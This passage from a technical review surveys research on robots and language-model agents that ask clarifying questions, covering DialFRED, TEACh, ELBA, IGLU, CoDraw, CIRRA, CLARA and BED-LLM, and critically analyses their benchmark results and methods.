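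The choice of question also mattered, since the learned questioner beat random questions by 5.7 points, about three standard errors. However, random questions alone provided 9.6 of the 15.3 points that the learned questioner gained over asking nothing, much as they did for Yang and colleagues' robot arm.

About two thirds of the tasks still failed when the robot had every available answer. The performer often couldn't find or handle an object even after the oracle had described it and said where it was. Choosing better among the three question types can't do much to fix that.

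The answers do not seem to have made the robot's routes more direct either. DialFRED also reports a path-weighted success rate, which gives less credit when the robot takes more steps than the expert. This rate rose from 11.4% without questions to 20.4% with the learned questioner, but ordinary success rose in almost the same proportion. Successful attempts therefore earned an average of about 0.6 of full credit in both cases, though the robot with answers may have been completing harder tasks.

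In seen rooms, the learned questioner scored 47.8%, compared with 43.4% when the performer received every answer. But the questioner's reinforcement learning had used the same 1,296 tasks, so its score partly measures how well it had adapted to them, and the unseen rooms are a fairer test. That adaptation may not explain the whole lead, because the method that asked at random when the performer hesitated had no such tuning and still scored 46.6%. The performer had also trained in the seen rooms, and may have done better in them with one answer than with three or four.

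### Withholding half the answers

People sometimes can't answer, so the researchers weakened the oracle to see how the questioner would respond. They chose one type of question at a time and had the oracle leave half of those questions unanswered:

| Answers withheld half the time | Questions per task | Location | Appearance | Direction | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 65% | 14% | 21% | 33.6 |
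| Location | 0.66 | 47% | 15% | 38% | 32.2 |
| Appearance | 0.40 | 92% | 4% | 4% | 32.4 |
| Direction | 0.61 | 51% | 45% | 4% | 33.0 |

With the full oracle, the questioner asked about as often as the annotators, who averaged 0.66 questions per task. But it asked for directions 21% of the time, compared with 6% for the annotators. This makes sense because the robot can follow an instruction like "turn right" more easily than it can recognise a silver knife.

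When location answers became unreliable, the questioner asked "28% fewer location questions and 81% more direction questions", according to *DialFRED*. These percentages are changes in each type's share of all questions. The questioner also asked slightly fewer questions overall, so location questions per task fell by a third, from 0.46 to 0.31, and direction questions per task rose by about two thirds, from 0.15 to 0.25.

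Switching from location questions to direction questions is sensible because both kinds of answer tell the robot which way to go. A planner would also switch if its answer model included a person who forgets where things are half the time. The questioner here didn't need anyone to measure the rate of forgetting and write it into a model, because it could learn from the rewards that location questions had become less useful.

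The other two rows are harder to explain this way. When the oracle withheld appearance answers, the questioner almost stopped asking for directions, although the directions were as reliable as before. When the oracle withheld directions, the share of appearance questions tripled, although knowing an object's colour doesn't tell a robot where to turn. Each training run may have produced a different mix of questions that worked about equally well.

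The four success rates fit this explanation, since they lie within 1.4 points of each other, about one standard error. The researchers suggest that location answers are probably the most useful because withholding them lowered success the most, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. They also note that a robot asking at random lost 2.2 to 2.4 points under the same conditions, while the learned questioner lost 0.6 to 1.4. The robot asking at random lost more in all three tests, which is some evidence that adapting helped, though a difference of about one point could still be chance.

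The weakened oracle sometimes failed to answer but never gave a false answer. False answers, such as saying that the mug is on the table when it is in the sink, are a harder problem. The performer learned from accurate answers, so nothing in its training would have taught it to disregard a false one.

### How often to let the robot ask

The researchers also varied how long the performer had to act before the questioner could ask again. The last column is calculated as before:

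| When the questioner may ask | Success rate (%) | Questions per task | Success minus cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step, with much smaller penalties | 34.7 | 21.39 | −72.3 |
| Every five steps | 33.6 | 0.71 | 30.1 |
| Every ten steps | 32.4 | 0.36 | 30.6 |
| When the performer hesitates | 33.0 | 0.31 | 31.5 |

For the first row, the researchers cut the penalty for a question from 0.05 to 0.002, and the penalty for one that the oracle can't answer from 0.1 to 0.01. The robot then asked 30 times as many questions as it did with five-step intervals, but its success rate was only 1.1 points higher. Users wouldn't tolerate 21 questions about a task as simple as picking up a fork. Under the original settings, the penalties for that many questions would add up to slightly more than the reward for success.

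This test changed both the timing and the penalties, so it can't show which led to so many questions. The penalty probably mattered a great deal, because an oracle will answer any number of questions and nothing else in training accounts for a person's limited patience.

Asking when the performer hesitates looks like the best trade-off between success and number of questions. It took less than half as many questions as asking every five steps, and its success rate was only 0.6 points lower, well within the margin of error. It ranks first in the last column, but the three methods that used the original penalties are so close that their order could easily change in another test.

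Hesitation is also an incomplete signal, because it concerns only the next action. A robot that has mistaken mug B for mug C may drive towards mug B without hesitating. Ding and colleagues raised this problem with judging ambiguity from a model's internal state. If it gets the chance to ask, a trained questioner can learn to do so in such cases by detecting features of the instruction or image that tend to precede failure.

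### DialMAT: the same questioner with a better performer

In 2023, a workshop at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, held a competition on DialFRED. *DialMAT* (Kaneda, Korekata and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning system, which kept the structure of the original questioner and improved the performer.

The new performer used larger pre-trained networks to interpret words and images. During training, the researchers also added small disturbances to its internal representations of the text, images and actions. They adjusted these disturbances using the gradient of the performer's error, to teach it to choose the right action even when its inputs were slightly inaccurate.

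Since the competition's test set was not public, Kaneda and colleagues split the 1,363 unseen validation tasks in two and reported results on 678 of them. Success rose from 31% with the original system to 39%. The improvement is about three standard errors, so it is fairly convincing. It is also several times larger than any difference between the learned questioners above, which again suggests that the performer limited success more than the choice of question did.

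However, the same system succeeded only 14% of the time on the hidden test set. Kaneda and colleagues give no hidden-test score for the original system, so it is unclear whether the hidden tasks were much harder or the new performer had become too well suited to the public ones. Success rates on the public tasks may not reliably predict how well these robots would do in other rooms.

### HELPER-X: asking without training

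The household agent in *HELPER-X* (2024) uses the June 2023 version of GPT-4, without training on DialFRED. The model receives a few worked examples similar to the current instruction, drawn from a memory with seven DialFRED examples, and writes a short program for the robot to run. Meanwhile, the robot builds a map of the room and records the objects it detects.

When the agent can't find an object or finds several similar ones, it needs to ask a question. It describes the situation to GPT-4, lists DialFRED's three question types and tells the model to choose the most informative and relevant one. The aim is similar to maximizing information gain, but GPT-4 chooses without calculating anything. A second prompt then turns the answer into code. For example, if the robot can't find the butter knife and is told that it is to the left on the countertop, the program turns the robot left and has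 it search near the countertop.

| Agent | Success rate without questions (%) | Success rate with questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HELPER-X | 16.48 | 18.96 |
| DialFRED's trained agent | 18.3 | 33.6 |

Asking therefore added 2.48 points for HELPER-X, compared with 15.3 for the trained agent. If the researchers had run all 1,363 tasks, the smaller gain would be 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. They do not state how many tasks they ran, and neither 18.96% nor 16.48% of 1,363 gives a whole number of tasks, so they evidently used a different set or counted the tasks differently. This makes the comparison between the two rows only approximate.

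The smaller gain has several possible explanations. HELPER-X already keeps a map and can search for objects by itself, so it may have needed the oracle's hints less. DialFRED's performer had also been trained on thousands of answers in the oracle's exact wording, while GPT-4 had to translate each answer into a search. And if HELPER-X often failed because it couldn't detect or handle objects, better information would not have prevented those failures.

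The researchers say the gain highlights the agent's "efficiency in question selection and response utilization". Showing this would require a count of the questions and a comparison with random ones, and they report neither. The experiment is also weak evidence of what current language models could do here, since GPT-4 is several generations old.

### From fixed questions to open dialogue

DialFRED itself seems to have few, if any, scores from 2025 or 2026. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) cites it as earlier work on asking questions in simulation. That paper's opening example is a robot that hears "Give me the mug" when there are several mugs on the table. Newer benchmarks mostly use tasks in which the robot must find one particular object and has more freedom in what it asks.

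*Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, 2025) replaces templated questions with ordinary language. The robot searches for a specific object and tries to bother the person as little as possible. When it detects a possible target, it first queries its own vision-language model to get a fuller description and estimate how reliable each detail is. A separate module then decides whether to ask the person, keep searching or stop. The method requires no training, so nobody has to set a penalty per question for reinforcement learning, but the module still has to judge when an interruption is worthwhile.

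*VL-LN Bench* (2025) comes closer to DialFRED's approach because it trains an agent on dialogues collected for the task and uses an oracle to answer the agent's questions. The trained agent beat earlier methods both with and without dialogue. It still asked less efficiently than people did, and 73% of its failures came from missing the target or mistaking another object for it, even when it had a detailed description. Being told that the mug is large, blue and on the table helps such a robot only if it can match those words to what its camera shows.

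## Learning to ask from human dialogues: TEACh and Minecraft

DialFRED's annotators answered their own questions, so they didn't have to make themselves understood to anyone else. Recordings of two people working together are closer to real dialogue. A robot could learn from these recordings by imitation, asking the kinds of questions people asked in similar situations.

In *TEACh*, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) paired crowdworkers in a simulated home. The Commander knew the task and its steps, had a map and could search for any object. The Follower could move around and handle objects, but didn't know the task at first. They typed to each other freely, without taking turns, while doing chores that ranged from watering a plant to preparing breakfast. About three quarters of the 4,365 sessions succeeded, and the dataset includes 3,047 of them. On average, a session took 14 messages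 and 132 actions by the Follower.

### Only one of the three benchmarks leaves room for a question

Padmakumar and colleagues built three benchmarks from these sessions:

| Benchmark | What the program receives | What it has to do | Can it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution from Dialogue History (EDH) | The messages and actions up to some point in a session | Carry out the Follower's next stretch of work | No |
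| Trajectory from Dialogue (TfD) | All the messages from a session | Carry out all the Follower's work | No |
| Two-Agent Task Completion (TATC) | Only what the two agents can observe | Play both roles from start to finish | Yes |

The first two replay a past conversation. If the human Follower asked where the mug was, the program reads the question and the reply, but it cannot ask about anything else it is unsure of, such as which cupboard to open.

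These benchmarks therefore test how well a robot uses answers to someone else's questions, and the first programs did this badly. On EDH tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the best version of a transformer network succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a version given the images but no words. On TfD, the network succeeded 0.2% of the time.

TATC allows real questions because the Follower can write to the Commander, but it doesn't require them. Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours writing rules for a pair of agents that completed 24.4% of the tasks. Their Commander looked up the next step and sent the Follower a list of actions with the screen positions to click, so the Follower had nothing to ask. The pair made coffee in 55% of attempts but never made toast or breakfast, because the researchers had not managed to write rules for every step.

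A Follower that had to learn from the data did much worse. In *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022) report a success rate of nearly zero for one such Follower, whose Commander simply passed on the text of each next step. In *JARVIS*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) claimed the best results so far on all three benchmarks, with a system that turns the dialogue into a list of steps and builds a map of the home. Their headline result is for EDH, where success in unfamiliar rooms rose from 6.1% to 15.8%. This is a real advance in following a conversation, but it doesn't measure how well a robot asks questions.

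### What the Followers asked

The recordings show what people ask when they have to carry out the task. Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents*, had annotators label every message with one or more of 18 dialogue acts, such as giving an instruction, acknowledging one or asking where something is. Two annotators who labelled the same 235 messages agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87.

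Six of the acts are questions about the task. Multiplying each act's total by the Followers' share of it gives these approximate counts:

| What the Follower asked for | Example | Number | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | "what should I do today?" | 4,010 | 51% |
| An object's location or related details | "where is the mug?" | 2,000 | 26% |
| Some other detail | "How many slices of tomato?" | 670 | 9% |
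| Confirmation | "Should I clean the cup?" | 540 | 7% |
| More work | "Is there anything else to do" | 500 | 6% |
| A choice between alternatives | "yellow or blue mug?" | 90 | 1% |

Together these questions make up nearly half of what the Followers wrote, or about 2.6 per session. In more than half of them, the Follower just asks what to do next. A household robot would seldom need to ask that, because its owner normally speaks first. Without the requests for an instruction or more work, about 1.1 clarification questions per session remain, and 61% of those are about location. DialFRED's annotators, who chose from a short menu, asked about location 72% of the time.

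In the kitchen with four mugs, a robot would need to offer the person a choice between alternatives, which is the rarest type of question in TEACh. Followers asked one about once in 34 sessions, and Gella and colleagues remark that clarification of ambiguity is relatively infrequent. This is probably largely because TEACh counts the coffee task as complete once any mug in the room is clean and full of coffee, so a Follower who sees four mugs can take the nearest. A robot that learned only from these sessions would get plenty of practice asking where mugs are but almost none asking which one the person wants.

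The share of location questions is also partly due to the Commander's search tool. Asking where the knife is makes sense when the other person can look it up at once, but less so when they have just come in from outside and may not know.

Gella and colleagues also tested imitation fairly directly, by training a language model to predict the next dialogue act from the conversation so far. On the Followers' messages in the unseen test sessions, it was right 29% of the time given only the text and 52% when also told who would speak next. Adding the correct labels for all the earlier messages raised this to 53%. Acknowledgements such as "perfect" make up about 36% of Followers' acts, so the better versions learned more than to always predict the most common act. The model had no view of the room, and it made predictions only at points where somebody had written something, so it could not learn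 when a silent robot should speak up.

### ELBA: asking when the next action is unclear

Shen, Bis and colleagues (2023), in *ELBA*, set out to build a TEACh agent that asks its own questions. They tested it on EDH, adding new questions and answers to the recorded conversation. At each step, the agent works as follows:

1. The performer reads the conversation, the images and its own past actions. It then assigns probabilities to the possible next actions and to the kinds of object that the action might involve.
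2. A confusion module checks how unsure these predictions are. If they are sure enough, the robot acts.
3. Otherwise, a planner, which is a language model trained on TEACh, writes the sub-goals that it expects to come next, such as "Find mug" and "Pickup mug".
4. A generator produces candidate questions, each already paired with an answer.
5. An evaluator scores how well each pair suits the current situation, and the robot picks one of the best at random, favouring higher scores.
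6. The performer predicts again as if it had heard that question and answer. If its confusion falls, the robot "asks" the question and acts on the new prediction. If not, it drops the pair and acts on the old one.

Shen and colleagues tried two measures of confusion. The first is the entropy of the predictions, and the robot asks a question when it exceeds 0.9. Uncertainty about the object counts only when the robot is about to handle something.

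The second measure is the size of a gradient, which shows how strongly a training step would push on the performer's internal state. Computing it normally requires the correct action, which the robot doesn't have, so the method treats the performer's most probable action as correct. At the output, the gradient for each action is its probability, with 1 subtracted for the action treated as correct. With two actions at 0.5 each, the values are −0.5 and 0.5, and the gradient's length is 0.71. At 0.95 and 0.05, the length is only 0.07. The method traces the gradient back to the internal state and compares its length there with a threshold of 1.2.

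Like the hesitation signal in DialFRED, both measures concern only the next action. The transformer ELBA builds on predicts a category of object, such as "mug", and not a particular mug. In a kitchen with four mugs, it could therefore predict picking up a mug with near certainty, leaving the measured confusion too low to trigger a question about which one.

The evaluator scores each question-answer pair by turning the pair and the situation into vectors and measuring how closely the vectors point in the same direction. It learned to match pairs to the moments they came from and distinguish them from pairs that belonged elsewhere. The score therefore measures how closely a pair imitates what came up in similar moments, not how much the robot would learn from the answer.

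### Where ELBA's answers come from

The generator in step 4 produces two kinds of question-answer pair. It makes the first kind by filling in templates. Three of the templates follow DialFRED and cover an object's location, its appearance and the direction to turn, with answers drawn largely from the simulator. The others cover the current or next sub-goal, with answers from the planner.

For free-form pairs, the generator starts with the answers, which are the planner's sub-goals and the nouns in them. For example, "Place the potato on the desk" yields "potato", "desk" and the whole phrase. A second language model, trained to write questions for reading-comprehension tests, then writes a question to fit each answer. The robot therefore answers its own questions, with no person or oracle involved. Shen and colleagues present the method's ability to work "without relying on the presence of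 an expert" as an advantage.

Having the robot answer its own questions is a serious weakness if the aim is to find out what someone wants. Suppose *S* is everything the robot has seen and heard, *G* is the person's goal, and the planner computes the answer *A* from *S*. Once *S* is known, *A* adds no information about *G*, so the mutual information *I*(*G*; *A* | *S*) is zero. The performer's entropy can still fall, because it may treat the planner's guess as fact. If the planner guessed that the person wanted mug A, the robot could ask itself "Which mug should I bring?", reply "the red one on the counter" and no longer be uncertain, even though mug A would still be the right one only four times in ten.

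Such a pair may also help because the planner has learned how chores usually go, and spelling out the next step can guide a performer that would otherwise wander. But that benefit comes from planning, and the robot could get it without phrasing the step as a question.

The check in step 6 causes a second problem, because the robot sees the answer before it decides whether to ask. With a real person, it would have to decide first, using an answer model to predict the possible replies. The check also rejects any answer that makes the robot less sure, and a truthful "no" about the most likely mug can do that. If the predictions in ELBA behaved like a belief about mugs, the robot would discard that "no" and fetch the wrong mug.

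### Small gains from many questions

Shen and colleagues compared ELBA with the same performer working without questions. Goal conditions are the separate requirements of a task, such as the mug being clean:

| Agent | Tasks completed, seen rooms (%) | Tasks completed, unseen rooms (%) | Goal conditions met, seen rooms (%) | Goal conditions met, unseen rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 15.1 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 3.3 |
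| ELBA with entropy | 15.8 | 5.7 | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| ELBA with gradients | 15.4 | 5.1 | 18.4 | 3.8 |

The researchers report these gains in relative terms. The 16% gain in success rate in unseen rooms, for example, is eight more successes per thousand tasks. They ran each version three times and the results varied little, but repeated runs don't remove the chance variation that comes from which tasks are in the test. Even on TEACh's full unseen test set of 2,270 tasks, a 5% success rate would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The 3.5-point rise in goal conditions met in seen rooms is more convincing.

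The source of the answers made little difference. In seen rooms, ELBA with entropy succeeded 16.0% of the time with only template questions and 15.6% with only free-form questions. In unseen rooms, each version succeeded 4.9% of the time, the same as the robot that asked nothing, and only the combination of both question types did better, at 5.7%. If the robot had needed facts from the simulator, the template version should have succeeded clearly more often than the free-form version.

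Another test kept the answers but replaced each question with either a blank or a placeholder for an unknown word. Success in seen rooms fell from 16.0% to 14.4% with the blank and 13.4% with the placeholder. Shen and colleagues conclude that valid questions are important. But both results are below the 15.1% of the robot that never asks, so the altered input may have disrupted a performer designed for complete question-and-answer pairs. Replacing the answers with false ones would have better tested whether the robot used the information in them.

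ELBA's best-known figure is a 57% cut in the number of questions. Asking when confused took an average of 44 questions per task, compared with 102 for a version that asked every three steps, but that version had a higher success rate. Even 44 is far more than the roughly 2.6 questions human Followers asked in an entire session, and an EDH task covers only part of a session. Under DialFRED's penalty of 0.05 per question, 44 questions would lose about twice the reward for success.

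Many of the questions also came at the wrong time. In a small user study with six stretches of work, participants judged 81% of the exchanges relevant to the task but only 61% relevant to the step the robot was on. In one failure, a robot that still had to find a salt shaker asked about the colour of the cabinet where the shaker would later go, and then went back and forth between the two. Shen and colleagues attribute such errors to the generator drawing on every future sub-goal in the planner's list, not just the next one.

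The idea may work better when the robot asks about something that has already gone wrong. Shen and colleagues added questions about errors to HELPER, the forerunner of HELPER-X, and success rose from the published 9.5% to 11.1%.

### Minecraft: predicting another person's question

The Minecraft-like data from Mohanty and colleagues comes from IGLU, a series of competitions on agents that build things from instructions. The researchers first had pairs of people build set structures together over several turns. A game took about an hour, and 47 completed games contained only 126 clarifying questions. The researchers then switched to the one-minute building exercise described earlier, which yielded 1,056 unclear instructions, each with at least one question. Most questions were about the colour, number or position of blocks, or about which existing blocks to change.

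To determine when to ask, programs had to predict whether the reader had marked an instruction as unclear. A language model given only the instruction reached an F-score of 0.732, and a network that also processed the grid of blocks reached 0.757. The best result, 0.761, came from putting a plain description of the blocks, organised by level and colour, before the instruction.

The paper does not say whether these scores refer to the unclear instructions. If they do, they are fairly good, since a program that called everything unclear would score 0.23. Seeing the blocks improved the scores only slightly, which suggests that many of the unclear instructions could be recognised from the words alone, as when someone asks for four blocks and names no colour. "Bring me the mug" is harder to recognise as unclear, because nothing in the sentence shows how many mugs there are.

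To choose what to ask, the programs ranked a pool of questions that people had asked, rather than writing their own. The goal was to rank the question that belonged to the given instruction first. The results are reported as mean reciprocal rank. For each instruction, a program gets 1 if the right question comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and 0 if it isn't in the first 20. An ordinary search method based on shared words scored 0.341, and the two trained systems scored 0.536 and 0.596.

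The better system learned to represent instructions and questions as vectors, with each instruction close to its own question and far from unrelated ones. Simple rules for shortening the pool of questions helped the other system. For instance, it could drop every question that mentioned blue if neither the instruction nor the scene contained anything blue.

Ranking is easy to score but leaves out much of the problem. The right question is always in the pool, whereas a robot in a new kitchen has to come up with its own about the mugs in front of it. The data also counts only one question per instruction as right. If the human reader had asked "Which colour is it?" about the mugs, a program that ranked "Where is it?" first would lose marks, although the second question brings more information when the person can answer it. Nobody answered the questions, so the data can't show which ones would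 have led to the right structure.

### What a recorded question leaves out

Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, argue that the people in a dataset should ask clarification questions of their own accord, while trying to complete a task. In their view, IGLU falls short because its two participants never interact, and DialFRED because its annotators only watch someone else do the task. Neither dataset captures how someone doing a task decides to stop and ask.

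They used CoDraw, an existing collection of 9,993 games in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another, who can't see it, tries to recreate it. They looked for requests that players made because they understood an instruction in general but found it too unclear to act on. They found 8,807, or 11% of what the drawing players wrote. The most common requests were about size, position and orientation, which a player chooses when placing a picture. Beyond these, the wording varied widely, and 94% of the distinct requests occurred only once.

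A robot that imitates human dialogues can learn which details people tend to leave out, match them to the choices it has to make, and pick up many natural ways of asking for them. *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?* (2023) makes the CoDraw data more useful for this by labelling what each clarification request was about.

When to ask is harder to learn from recordings, because players may stay silent for several reasons. In 59% of the CoDraw games, the drawing player never asked for clarification. Some of these players will have had clear instructions, but others, as Madureira and Schlangen acknowledge, may have been unwilling to ask. The final drawings averaged about 4.2 out of 5 for similarity to the original, so many players evidently settled for a slightly wrong drawing. A program trained to copy them would learn to treat their instructions as clear.

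Madureira and Schlangen also explain why it can be sensible to leave instructions vague. Two players who want to save effort overall can leave an instruction unclear if spelling everything out would take longer than answering a question. The listener, in turn, should ask only when the likely information is worth the effort. A recorded question therefore reflects how much effort it took those two players to type and reply in that game. The right rate of asking could be quite different for someone who is cooking while a robot talks to them.

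Even for humans, the measured rate of clarification questions depends on the definition. Madureira and Schlangen cite two annotations of an earlier collection of Minecraft dialogues, in which clarification questions made up 26% of the messages under one definition and 19% under another. In TEACh, they count only the requests for some other detail as related to the kind they study. There are about 0.2 of these per session, compared with 1.1 on the broader count above and 0.9 per game in CoDraw.

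DialFRED's questioner avoided some of these problems because it later learned from the results of its own questions, which fixed recordings don't allow.

The most basic difficulty is that the robot and the person in the recording are unsure about different things. A human Follower can see that the mug in the sink is dirty, so doesn't ask about it. A robot whose camera can't tell a dirty mug from a clean one would learn from that recording to stay silent too, even though it needs to ask.

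## Language models that propose and rank questions

Given the instruction and a description of the kitchen, a language model can write "Would you like the red mug or one of the blue ones?" without needing any recordings of people choosing mugs. The wording is usually fine, but the robot still has to determine whether this is the best question to ask.

A language model can list candidate goals, write questions, and serve as the answer model by predicting how the person would answer each question under each goal. With direct prompting, the robot asks the language model only for a question, so nobody can see which goals and predicted answers led to it. With explicit selection, the robot requests the goals, questions, and predicted answers separately, then calculates which question to ask.

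### Requesting a question directly

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) prompt a model to write a robot arm's questions. The arm puts a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. Its control software generates ten possible motions, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, a vision-language model, describes the predicted results in sentences such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The system merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above".

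Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, then lists the goals the person might have and gives each a probability. For "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", it should list the left hole and the right hole. It also scores how well each description fits each goal, and the system averages these scores, weighted by each goal's probability. This helps when the ten motions are too alike. If all ten put the block in the right hole and the model puts the chance that the person is right-handed at 80%, "None of the above" scores about 0.2. When Yuan and colleagues requested the scores in a single step, the model strongly favoured the right hole and did not account for the possibility that the person was left-handed.

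Like KnowNo, this system uses a cut-off chosen from example cases to decide which options to keep. It aims to keep every acceptable option, so that the person sees the whole choice, whereas KnowNo aims to keep at least one. If several options remain, the robot gives the model the instruction and the options and asks it to write one concise, polite question that presents them clearly. The robot then prompts the model to rewrite the instruction to include the person's answer, and scores the options again. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to guide the arm with hand controls.

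The researchers ran 20 trials with ambiguous instructions about the cup, such as "move the cup to a bin". Converted from percentages to trials, the results were:

| System | Succeeded | Acted and failed | Rightly asked for physical help | Asked for physical help needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration or questions | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Calibration and questions | 13 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The robot succeeded in only three more trials, but failed actions fell from eight to two. In another five trials, it recognised that none of its motions would do what the person wanted, which can happen when, for example, a robot knows the right bin but can't reach it.

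The table shows the combined effect of calibration and questions. The researchers also measured how often the robot asked and how many options it kept, but these measures mainly describe when the robot asks rather than the content of its questions. The test would also be poor for comparing questions, because there are only two bins and any question that names both should resolve the ambiguity.

Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, consider a household robot that receives a new instruction while it is still busy with an earlier one. A language model receives a list of the robot's skills, the locations in the home and the current situation. It checks whether each action in the instruction matches exactly one skill and has a definite location. If not, it writes a question with a short list of possible answers, limited to the robot's skills and known locations. After the person replies,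 the model rewrites the instruction with the missing skill or location filled in.

Limiting the answers in this way should stop the robot from offering to do things it can't. However, the two checks do not cover the choice between similar objects. CIRRA's test instructions include "Bring me my mug", and the benchmark describes locations by room. If all four mugs were in the kitchen, the instruction would match one skill and one location, so a robot that made only these checks would have no reason to ask which mug.

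The benchmark has 120 text episodes. Each one stops when a new instruction arrives, and the robot must choose whether to fit the task into its current work, leave it for later, interrupt what it is doing or ask a question. Asking is correct in 21 episodes. Using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, CIRRA made the right decision 74.2% of the time. In most of its 31 errors, it asked a question, so it asked unnecessarily in at least 16 of the other 99 episodes.

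CIRRA gets credit for deciding to ask, regardless of what it asks, and nobody answers its questions. In some episodes, it is debatable whether the robot should ask at all. Nine of the 21 correct questions follow from a rule that vague destinations never identify a place, so the robot is supposed to ask for clarification when it hears "The kitchen recycling goes out too." Many people would find that annoying. The researchers also tested CIRRA on a humanoid robot, but left ambiguous instructions out of those trials.

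CIRRA improved these decisions less when it used a larger model. With Qwen3-32B, CIRRA scored 91.6%, while simply prompting the same model to pick one of the four reactions scored 87.5%. With the 8B model, the gap was 15 points.

Some instructions have no single target object. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) deals with requests such as "tidy the desk up". (A 2023 system with the same name is unrelated.) Llama 3.2 11B receives a photograph of the desk and guidelines for the conversation. It should find out which objects to move, store or group together, confirm which containers they go in, and stop once it has enough information. It might ask whether the books should go on the shelf or stay stacked on the table. The model then writes a description of the finished scene, and image software turns this into a picture for the person to check.

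The picture could reveal a misunderstanding that more questions would miss. Someone may not think to mention that the lamp should stay where it is until they see it in the wrong place. No robot moved anything in the tests, though. Six people tried three scenes and rated the results from 1 to 5:

| System | The image matched what I wanted | I was satisfied with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash without a dialogue | 1.40 | 1.30 |
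| CLARA's dialogue, then Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.97 | 3.17 |
| CLARA's dialogue, then its own image software | 2.90 | 3.37 |

The first two systems used the same model to produce the image, so the dialogue probably accounts for most of the difference between them. But a different dialogue, or asking people for a longer initial instruction, might have worked as well. The average rating for matching what people wanted was still just below the middle of the scale. Bekris and colleagues did this work in early 2025 and note that their comparisons reflect the models of that time.

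To judge the questions themselves, researchers would need to keep the goals, the robot and the handling of answers the same and change only the question. Terashima and colleagues came closer when they compared their method with letting Gemini 3.0 Pro write questions freely.

### Comparing several questions before asking one

Kobalczyk and colleagues suspected that language models were better at producing possible solutions than at writing questions to tell those solutions apart, perhaps because their training text contained few clarifying questions. Their method, active task disambiguation, therefore has the model produce solutions and uses them to score its questions. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, developed the idea further. (BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing informative experiments.) Both methods repeat six steps:

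1. Sample candidate goals. The model lists varied things that the person could mean, given the answers so far. The program treats them as equally likely.
2. Sample questions. The model writes several. BED-LLM can also show it the candidate goals and request questions that split them roughly in half.
3. Predict the answers. The model considers each goal with each question and predicts the reply. Kobalczyk and colleagues record a single answer, whereas BED-LLM obtains a probability for each possible answer.
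4. Calculate each question's expected information gain from these predictions.
5. Ask the question with the highest gain.
6. Filter the goals. The model checks each goal against the person's replies, and the program discards any that don't fit. It then samples new ones to fill the gaps.

Using probabilities in step 3 lets the program recognise questions whose answers would be uncertain even if it knew the goal. Suppose that the model has to identify a famous man born in the 20th century, and its candidates include Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and Banksy. Choudhury and colleagues use these made-up scores as an illustration:

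| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the man were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Was he born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answers to the first two questions are already clear. The question about metal has the same flaw as "Did you sleep well?", because even someone who knew the man was Elvis Presley would have to guess the answer.

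Calculating the average entropy in the third column takes no extra calls to the model, because both columns use the same predictions. But it requires probabilities, which a program doesn't have if it records only one answer for each goal.

### How much the calculation helped

In their animal game, Kobalczyk and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. In one, the model wrote a single question, and in the other it wrote five and chose the best itself. Questions chosen by information gain led to the right animal more reliably. The advantage was large with GPT-3.5-turbo but much smaller with GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model.

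They also tested the method on programming, where a user's description of a function often leaves out special cases. The system either shows the user an input and an output and asks whether the output is correct (a closed question), or shows only the input and asks what the output should be (an open question). It predicts the answers by running each candidate program on the input rather than having the model guess them.

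The researchers selected 48 tasks from two sets of programming problems and allowed up to four questions per task. As before, questions with a high expected gain led to more accurate programs than questions the model wrote directly, and the advantage was smaller for the more capable model. Open questions could be more informative, though the researchers note that a person would find them harder to answer. A ready-made program supplied the correct answers in this test, so answering required no reasoning and "I don't know" was never a response.

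BED-LLM's main test was the full game of Twenty Questions, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things to identify. The players were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024. A second language model knew the target and answered each question without seeing the rest of the conversation. The table shows success rates at the end of the game, averaged over the six models:

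| How the program chose its questions | Animals (%) | Celebrities (%) | Things (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote one question | 35.8 | 28.2 | 27.0 | 30.3 |
| The model reasoned first, then wrote one | 43.7 | 41.2 | 33.7 | 39.5 |
| The model picked from BED-LLM's candidates | 50.2 | 35.3 | 30.2 | 38.6 |
| Most even split, with one predicted answer per goal | 74.5 | 52.2 | 39.7 | 55.4 |
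| Highest entropy of the answer | 76.2 | 54.7 | 42.0 | 57.6 |
| Highest expected gain (BED-LLM) | 85.5 | 74.3 | 52.3 | 70.7 |

The 40-point gap between the first and last rows exaggerates the benefit of better questions, because BED-LLM also checks its candidate goals against the earlier answers before it guesses, and a program that only prompts the model does not. The third row is a fairer comparison. There, the model chose from the same kind of candidate questions and the program checked its goals in the same way, but BED-LLM still did 32 points better. The models could evidently write useful questions but were poor at picking the most useful one.

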